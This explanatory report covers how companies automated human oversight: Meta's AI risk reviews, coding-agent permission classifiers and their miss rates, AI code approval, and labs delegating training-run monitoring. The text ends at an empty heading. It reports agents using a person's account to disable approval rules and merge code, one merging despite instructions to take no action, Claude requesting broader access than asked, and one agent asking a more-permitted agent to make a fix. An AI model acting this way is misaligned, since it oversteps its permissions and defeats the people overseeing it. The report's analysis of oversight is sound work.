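In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, published by NPR in May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) used internal documents they had obtained to report that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The product team usually decides whether to request a human review.

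Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true, since a sensitive area can include many minor changes, but in that case a lot depends on who decides that a change is low-risk. Decisions for users in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

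Reviewers may also have lost some of their power to stop a product. EMARKETER cites a February 2025 report by the technology news site The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, most of them held by employees who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that with better automation "we don't need as many roles", as quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta kept the function, and has said that over 3,000 people work mainly on privacy, though many of them do things other than review products.

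By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most cases. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, says the goal is to make manual work "the fallback" in a programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. Experts double-check for accuracy and focus on the most novel and serious problems. Protti doesn't say whether they check every result or a sample.

Meta later considered replacing staff much more widely. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, that the company had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered. So Meta had automated much of its ethical review, and cut reviewers' jobs, before it found that it couldn't yet do the same for other teams. A second 90% figure, from Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace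 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to the people who moderate users' posts, not those who review products.

### Why the review was easy to automate

Protti recalls that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard intake forms before a review could start. Meta had also introduced a common decision framework, which made reviews more uniform and let software reuse decisions on similar projects. The 1,400 reviews a month, or almost 17,000 a year, could also provide training data, which is sometimes scarce for ethical decisions.

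Some of the rules are also precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. The FTC order, for instance, forbids Meta to use certain phone numbers for advertising if users gave them only to secure their accounts. If the data is labeled with the reason Meta collected it, a program can block the forbidden use. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta now enforces privacy requirements in code at the point where its systems access data. A program cannot use such labels to determine whether a chatbot will make a lonely teenager dependent on it.

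Incentives also favoured automation. Review delays launches, and Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. If a weaker review lets a harmful feature through, most of the harm falls on users and may take months or years to emerge. Nobody can count the harms that a stricter reviewer would have prevented, whereas a breast-screening programme can count the cancers it missed. Managers would therefore see the faster launches immediately but might never notice that the quality of review had declined.

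### The arguments for and against

The best argument for automation is that experts were spending their time on the wrong cases. If software took 90% of 1,400 monthly reviews, people would be left with 140, and the same staff could spend ten times as long on each. Software can also flag a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is cheaper to fix, and keep checking after launch. Protti adds that hundreds of data protection laws exist around the world and that they keep changing. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could cut duplicated effort, but that people still need to check them. But Meta cut reviewers within months of the change, so not all the freed time can have gone into the difficult cases.

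Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objects that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He says some earlier self-assessments turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. This is a serious problem for the new process because the AI starts from the product team's answers when it makes a decision. A team that doesn't recognise a risk won't describe it and probably won't ask for a human review. Another former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition would create higher risks.

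*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, argues that AI can only repeat patterns from past reviews and so can't identify new risks. That is too strong, since a language model can suggest ways to misuse a feature that no past review mentions. The paper argues more convincingly that if Meta approved too many risky products in the past, a system that learns from those approvals will keep approving similar ones. It also points out that automation removes employees who might have objected or become whistleblowers.

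Human review at Meta also had failures. AdExchanger reported that the outside assessor found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme while people were still doing most of the reviewing. There is no public comparison of how many harmful products got through before and after the change, so neither supporters nor critics of automation can show that the kind of review they prefer works better.

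### When ordinary software passes every review

Canale provides a controlled test of how well AI can do corporate reviews. *The Last Human Gate* uses 300 synthetic projects in which a company buys, connects or builds software. Each project goes through five or six reviews, on matters such as contracts, security and compliance. To pass a review, an AI system has to reach the right decision, identify the right problems and remedies, stay within its authority and quote its evidence exactly.

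| System | Single reviews passed | Complete routes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% |
| Ordinary rule-based software | 100% | 100% |

Small failure rates add up across reviews, as they do in an AI chain. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of the six reviews passes all six only about 74% of the time if its failures are unrelated.

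Gemini's failures were milder than its score suggests. It reached the right decision in every review, and all 85 of its failures were in how it quoted the evidence. In one, it correctly refused to let a project proceed but listed two facts in the wrong order. If formatting differences like this don't count, Gemini passes 99% of reviews and 95% of routes. It cost about 4 cents a review. The other models made a few mistakes that were more serious. Luna, for example, approved a contract review even though a required data-processing agreement was missing.

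The models were also less consistent than advocates of automation usually suggest. Canale ran 15 of the projects three more times. Gemini passed nine of them every time, but passed five in some runs and failed them in others.

The rule-based software's perfect score is the most informative result, though it was predictable. The software received every relevant fact in a structured record and applied rules that Canale had already coded, and the same rules determined the correct answers. Someone had therefore decided what counted as a risk, and how serious it was, before the test began. Once a review is reduced to rules and recorded facts, software can do it without a person or a language model. A language model may still help find the facts in messy documents, but this test didn't measure that separately.

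The result therefore doesn't show that software can do ethical review. The test measured whether a system followed the rules, not whether the rules would protect anyone. Reaching the right decision also depended on having the right facts. Canale made two versions of a project, and the text of the 26 Word documents was identical in both. Only a separate data file showed that the background check on the supplier had a different result, which changed the right decision from approval to a request for more work. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the answers to a questionnaire can't find a risk that the questions don't cover.

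### How much human work automation saves

Canale's threshold for saving labour compares the human hours left after automation with the hours before. If the old process needed no upkeep, the share of work that remains is

φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b.

φ is the share of the original hours that went to exceptions, and η is the time an exception takes now divided by the time it took before. μ is the time people still spend checking routine cases, as a share of the time those cases originally took. The last two terms are extra correction (*r*) and system upkeep (*b*), both as shares of the original hours. Automation saves work only if the total is below 1.

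Suppose a company has 80 routine reviews that take half an hour each and 20 exceptions that take three hours each. The exceptions make up a fifth of the cases but take 60 of the 100 hours, so φ is 0.6.

| | Hours on routine reviews | Hours on exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI does the routine reviews, nobody checks | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A person checks each for 15 minutes | 20 | 60 | 80 |
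| A person checks each for 30 minutes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 15-minute checks, and exceptions now take 4 hours | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Automating 80% of the cases removes at most 40% of the hours, and spending half an hour checking each routine case would cancel that saving. A company that wants to save labour therefore has a strong reason to check lightly or not at all. To cut the hours by 80%, it would have to drop every routine check and reduce the time spent on each exception from three hours to one.

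Canale forecasts a cut of at least that size in this kind of review by September 2033, but none of the paper's four scenarios reaches it. Each starts with work for 140 full-time employees and automates the same share of cases. The remaining work requires between 44 and 169 employees, depending on how much checking, exception handling, correction and upkeep is needed.

Meta's 90% is likewise a share of assessments, not of hours. With the times in the example, automating 90 reviews out of 100 would remove at most 60% of the work. Some of the hours may also have moved to the product teams, who now fill in the questionnaire and confirm that they have met the requirements. Canale counts those hours too, since giving a task to another department doesn't save labour. Meta's scale does help. In one of Canale's examples, automating a route increases human work by 45% at five reviews a month, because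 the upkeep is spread over so few cases, but reduces it by 7% at 95 reviews a month.

### Who decides what the rules should be

Applying a rule is a different task from deciding what the rule should be. A rule might bar chatbots from giving minors medical advice. Software can check whether a new chatbot complies, but someone has to decide whether minors should have access to such a chatbot at all. Protti writes that people still "make the rules" for how Meta uses and oversees AI. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, who oppose the change, agree that the company's leaders set its policy.

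Keeping people in that role doesn't guarantee good rules. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it, and Meta changed it only after news reports. Software that applied the policy perfectly would always have passed a chatbot that did this. A human reviewer might have objected, but when other employees reportedly objected to letting minors use chatbots capable of sexual role-play, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, largely ignored them.

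Reviewers who apply rules case by case can still influence those rules, because they notice when a product raises a problem that no rule covers. One current employee told Allyn and Bond that the reviewers' purpose was to provide "the human perspective of how things can go wrong". If the product team chooses which projects people review, such a problem may never reach a reviewer. The team also has a reason not to request a human review, which could delay its launch.

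At Meta, software took over much of the routine work of applying rules early on, while executives and a smaller group of experts still decided what the rules should be. Each of those decisions has a larger effect than any single review because it applies to thousands of products. But the reviewers who lost their jobs did not move up to setting the rules.

The FTC order gives an outside assessor a way to test the new process. The assessor is not allowed to rely mainly on what Meta's managers say, and could have independent experts review a random sample of products that received an instant decision, without showing them the AI's answer. The assessments continue every two years until 2040, but they cover only privacy, so the order doesn't require a test of how well Meta's software judges social harm.

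## Coding agents: approving actions and reviewing code

Meta automated reviews of what its products might do to users. Software companies also check the code itself, in two main ways: a programmer approves an AI agent's actions while it works, and someone reviews the code before release. Since 2025, companies have been automating both checks.

### What passed to agents

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. It works within a seven-step workflow: choosing what to build, planning it, writing the code, running it, testing it, reviewing it and releasing it. Reviewers usually look at a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone has to merge into the shared code before it can reach users.

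At companies that rely heavily on agents, the division of work has changed roughly as follows:

| Step | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | People | Mostly people, though agents pick up some bug reports unasked |
| Plan | People | Agents often propose a plan, and people accept, change or reject it |
| Write | Mostly people | Mostly agents |
| Run | Agents run commands, and people approve them one by one | Agents run commands, and a second AI system blocks risky ones |
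| Test | People, with automated tests | Agents write and run most tests |
| Review | People | AI reviews nearly everything, and people read critical code |
| Release | People | Agents merge many changes, and people approve sensitive ones |

Agents took over writing code first. Before Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, according to company figures that skybrian quotes in *When AI builds itself*. At the start, people still supervised closely. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu of the Claude Code team recalls reading every permission request very carefully and often refusing. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (August 2025) describes a procedure in which the company's own agent opened a pull request and asked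 for a review, and the user had the final say.

Some of the choosing and planning has since moved to agents. Wu's team can tell an agent in its chat channels to watch for bug reports and open a pull request to fix each one. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company also lets teams approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. Meta did something similar, but Claude draws on past decisions and Anthropic's other systems as well as the team's own description.

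### Planning decisions and execution decisions

In a typical Claude Code session, people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. These figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

An AI model made the attributions by listing the meaningful decisions in each session, classifying each as planning or execution, and crediting it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished. Execution decisions cover how to carry it out, such as which files to edit and which commands to run. Suppose a user asks for a page that lists late payments and decides that "late" means 30 days, but lets Claude choose how to sort the list. Claude also picks the files, the database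 query and the test commands. The user has made two of the three planning decisions and none of the three execution decisions.

The percentages count every decision equally, so they don't measure how much each decision matters. Choosing which command to run counts as an execution decision even if the command deletes a customer database. The model's attributions are also hard to check, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

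The study excluded use through other companies' code editors and non-interactive use, such as automated programs that call Claude Code and runs where a user gives one prompt and leaves. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions when they aren't there to answer questions, so their share of planning across all use is likely below 70%.

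Knowing the subject seems to help people direct the agent. Sessions by users the model rated as novices ended in verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for other users. The rating was for expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. But the same kind of model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who writes clearly may be rated higher on both.

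### How supervision changes with experience

Users had long been able to let Claude Code act without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did it in over 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, which typically lasts about 45 seconds.)

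Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who dislike the tool may quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Users made about 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude mid-task in about 3% of turns.

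Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions return some planning decisions to the user, but only those where Claude recognises that it needs help.

### Automating the permission prompt

By mid-2026 many users had weakened the permission check. About half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. These figures are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced a replacement for most prompts.

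In auto mode, a classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment before Claude takes it. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

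A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.8% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

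| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers overall | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than people whose own work is at risk. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything, since the payroll company Gusto reports a block in only about 10% of its sessions. But the study doesn't report a false alarm rate to compare with the 89%.

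Anthropic was also assessing its own product. Among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. In one set of tests, the classifier still missed 7% of attacks after Anthropic strengthened it. In the other, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested.

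Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people stop reading repeated prompts and that auto mode is better than asking them to approve everything. But in his *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants more independent confirmation that the system withstands attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that safety doesn't depend on a classifier recognising every bad action.

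Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has made a similar classifier the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. When an action is blocked, the agent usually reads the classifier's explanation and finds another way.

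Users still have to make some decisions themselves. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode never allows some actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere, so a user who wants to take one of them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use) themselves.

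### Who reads the code

Agents produce far more code than people used to, and someone has to decide how much of it to read. The software company Honeycomb merged about 30 changes on a peak weekday in early 2025 and about 74 in April 2026. If its engineers spent the same total time on review, each change would get about 40% as much review time as before.

The best comparison of how people review agents' code comes from public projects on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 61% had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing only about 16%. This sounds like a collapse in human review, but the picture changes if we look only at projects that also had pull requests written by people:

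| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI reviewed it | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part | 30% | 31% |

People were about equally likely to take part in reviewing agents' work and other people's work, but about 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on other people's work. Many of the remaining comments may not have involved close reading either, since Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and detailed criticism in the same category. The records also can't show when someone read a change without commenting.

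Projects seem to choose which agent changes to check. Among projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The unreviewed share has been falling. Leaving test changes unreviewed is riskier than it looks because a weak test can let later mistakes through unnoticed.

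Evidence on waiting times conflicts. In that study, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month, but in companies, review seems to have slowed. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high AI use. Median review time more than quintupled and incidents per pull request more than tripled, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. Hyrax (2026) cites another industry benchmark in which AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for a reviewer to start. Both results could be right, because changes that nobody reviews merge quickly while large ones wait. In that benchmark, the largest quarter of agents' pull requests had at least 408 lines, compared with at least 157 for the largest quarter of unassisted ones. The rise in incidents is worrying, but AI may not have caused all of it, since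 teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed much else at the same time.

### Letting AI approve code

AI reviewers find problems that people miss or never get round to looking for. After Anthropic introduced one, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* stated that the tool would not approve changes, because approval was "still a human call".

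By July, the Claude Code team was letting AI alone review changes to the "outer layers" of its product. In Willison's interview, Wu describes the transition, which took more than six months. At first people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch every problem in certain files, people stopped reviewing those files. After an incident, the team added the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer. Designated owners still read every change to the most critical code, such as the core of the product.

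The evidence for withdrawing human reviewers is weak. A team can tell whether the AI caught every problem only by finding the problems another way, and once people stop reading a file, they mostly learn of missed errors when something breaks. Anthropic partly addresses this by having people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes, and Clinton says the security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers. The customer service company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, reports that its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while it doubled how often it released code. These are the companies' own accounts, and Intercom's figures don't show what would have happened with human review.

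GitHub offers its customers the same choice. Since September 2026, its Copilot reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

Even where the rules require a second person to approve a change, an agent may give the approval. Manji (2026, *Who Approved This?*) studied a three-person engineering team at a London fintech startup, where Manji is the technical lead. Over two weeks in October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main code, excluding routine updates by bots. All had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account, so an auditor would see it as Manji's. Manji had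 decided some of these and left others to agents, but kept no record of which.

The same account could change the rules. Agents had earlier used it to switch off the approval requirement, merge changes and switch the requirement back on. One agent had merged two pull requests despite written instructions to do research and take no action. Manji concludes that agents need their own accounts, that only approvals from people's accounts should count, and that only people should be able to change the protections.

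The two engineers said their review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data, and added little when they only read the changes. One ran an agent's test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed. This is only suggestive, because there were just two respondents and both report to Manji, but it matches the refund letter and the fruit-fly result, where the output didn't contain the evidence needed to check it.

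### Amazon after its outages

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

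Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one incident involved such a tool and that AI wrote none of the code at fault. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the site.

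NDTV, citing Business Insider, later described a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviewers for each change to about 335 critical systems. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to all changes, whether or not they were made with AI. Amazon apparently added human review after the outages, but this isn't clear evidence that it restored senior sign-off because of AI. A second reviewer would have helped with the wiki error only if they knew the page was out of date.

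### Attention saved, or a layer lost

The argument for dropping permission prompts is that people have limited attention and should focus it on the decisions that matter most. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just want a different design. But the figure suggests that many people read plans and act on what they read, and a plan shapes everything the agent does next.

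Anthropic's experiment suggests that relying on auto mode alone lost very little protection. Auto mode stopped 937 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116, so using both checks would have stopped 943. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

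Fatigue only partly explains why people did so badly. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a company that only showed fewer prompts could not count on people to catch most of them. The improvement in the experiment came from a better checker, not from testers being less tired.

It is less certain that people use the time they save to supervise better. Anthropic's figures don't show whether users read plans or code more carefully in auto mode, but they do show that users in companies that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers have no more hours than before, they have about 20% less time for each pull request. A company could test whether programmers supervise better in auto mode by assigning them to it at random, planting faults in some plans and pull requests, and counting how many each group catches.

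Even people who review plans and code carefully can miss what an agent does in between. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The request was fine, and a reviewer who saw only the final code might never have learned which role Claude had used. Auto mode caught the action. When auto mode misses one like it, neither approving the plan nor reviewing the code is likely to help, so preventing harm largely depends on having limited the agent's access beforehand.

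Clinton describes a case where limits on access and a human check were both useful. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults but has no permission to change code. After an upgrade to its model, the agent messaged another agent that had permission and asked it to make the fix. A required human review stopped the change. Clinton had based the limits on an agent's own permissions, and now also considers which other agents it can reach.

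## AI laboratories: choosing experiments and watching training runs

Much of the code in an AI laboratory exists to run experiments or train models. Once agents write that code, someone still has to choose the experiments, watch the training runs for faults and decide whether to release the result. Laboratories are quickly handing the watching to agents, but they say that people still choose the research and decide what to release.

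### Six phases of research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers work, sorts what agents produce into six phases. The phases come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. A team that wants to make a chatbot better at arithmetic might go through them like this:

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources | Choose arithmetic over poetry, and give it 500 chips for a month |
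| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Propose training on worked solutions, and plan a comparison with the old method |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the training program and collect 100,000 solutions |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users | Start the training, watch it and deal with a faulty chip |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Check whether the model improved or had already seen the test questions |
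| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Tell managers what happened |

A mistake in deciding what to work on can waste all the work that follows, since careful work on arithmetic doesn't help if the team should have been working on something else. But the phases also form a loop. What a team finds and reports shapes its next decision, so a person can make every decision and still depend heavily on whoever did the analysis.

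### What agents complete without help

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. In October, researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays a day each, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure how long agents run, so a night spent on a dead end counts as much as a night spent finding a better way to train a model. Researchers do seem to value the help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

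OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Kind of task | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
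| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August–18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August–18 October | 25% |

Agents finished some of the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October with help. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. In a simple count, redirecting the whole experiment and supplying a missing file would each be one intervention.

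For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or failure, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This favours tasks with definite outcomes, such as fixing a program that crashes, over tasks such as deciding whether an idea deserves another month. OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. Suppose they delegated only monitoring tasks, which agents complete 79% of the time, and serving-code tasks, which agents complete 25% of the time. If 10 of every 100 tasks were monitoring, agents would complete about 30 of the 100. If 50 were monitoring, they would complete 52 without improving at either kind. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. The figures are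 good evidence that delegation now works more often, but not that agents became twice as capable.

OpenAI also estimates that its researchers' own contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI connects the increase with new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so it doesn't show that agents freed people for more important work. The estimate also groups work by subject, so it doesn't distinguish a week spent choosing safety experiments from one spent repairing code for them.

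Technical support provides a more direct sign of change. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped its sessions so it can work on improving its systems instead.

### Watching a run and deciding whether to continue it

In a large training run, thousands of chips may adjust a model over weeks, and an unnoticed fault can waste much of that time. An agent monitoring the run might detect a jump in the model's errors, trace the problem to one bad chip and restart from the last saved copy. Fitts and Bainbridge thought people did this kind of monitoring badly, so it makes sense to automate it.

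Deciding whether a run should continue is a different task from monitoring it. A run without faults can still be a poor use of the chips because the model is improving less than researchers had hoped. It can also produce a model with abilities that worry the laboratory. Epoch's taxonomy puts monitoring under "run" and the choice of what to continue under "decide".

The two tasks affect each other. A manager who hears of no problem will usually let the run continue, so an agent that chooses which anomalies to report has some influence over whether it continues.

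### Who makes the plans

High-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produce, but the agents could still be choosing the experiments, because plans are short. An agent might use 100 words to say which of three ideas to pursue and then write 20,000 words of code to test it, so planning would be about 0.5% of its output even if it chose every experiment that month. Counting decisions is more informative. Anthropic did this for ordinary coding sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions.

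*rTaste* (2026), a study of agents' research judgement, cites better evidence that people still plan the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories and saw no sign that any of them depended on agents to choose its research agenda or decide its budget. OpenAI likewise says that people set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

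Agents can still influence an agenda that people formally set. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Staff at an AI company may work differently from university scientists, but AI seems to be starting to contribute ideas there too. In interviews about GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had developed earlier in the year, the company's staff credited people with the ideas they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

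### Testing research judgement

People would keep choosing experiments for longer if machines were bad at it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this skill. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark supplies the problem, so it measures only how well a model designs and interprets experiments.

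It has eight new, open-ended tasks that resemble work at a frontier laboratory. The model proposes an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gains little from being a better programmer.

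Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. They measured experimental taste by efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the expert's result with half the computing time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, which means it would need about 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 23. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

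The lead may be smaller than that, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each task had an average of three experts, so their best attempt may also fall short of what a laboratory's top researchers could do. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have kept to an older trend of doubling about every 15 months. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people will keep designing experiments because machines have no judgement about them.

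Models seem weaker at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong views. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about 10 points either way. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may prefer the wrong proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so the researchers were choosing among an AI system's ideas.

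In *rTaste*, each agent reads a recent paper, proposes five inexpensive experiments, predicts which will reach a set threshold and ranks them before anyone runs them. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals. Such an agent could carry out every experiment correctly and still waste a laboratory's budget. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that frontier agents perform poorly when the research has no fixed goal, though it leaves open whether this will hold back the automation of AI research.

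Research judgement therefore involves more than one skill, and people may lose some of these skills while keeping others. Models can already compete with experts at deciding what to try next on a given problem, but people still appear to be better at deciding which problems are worth working on. There is much less evidence for the second claim, and the best models have changed since some of these tests.

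### How much research Claude leads

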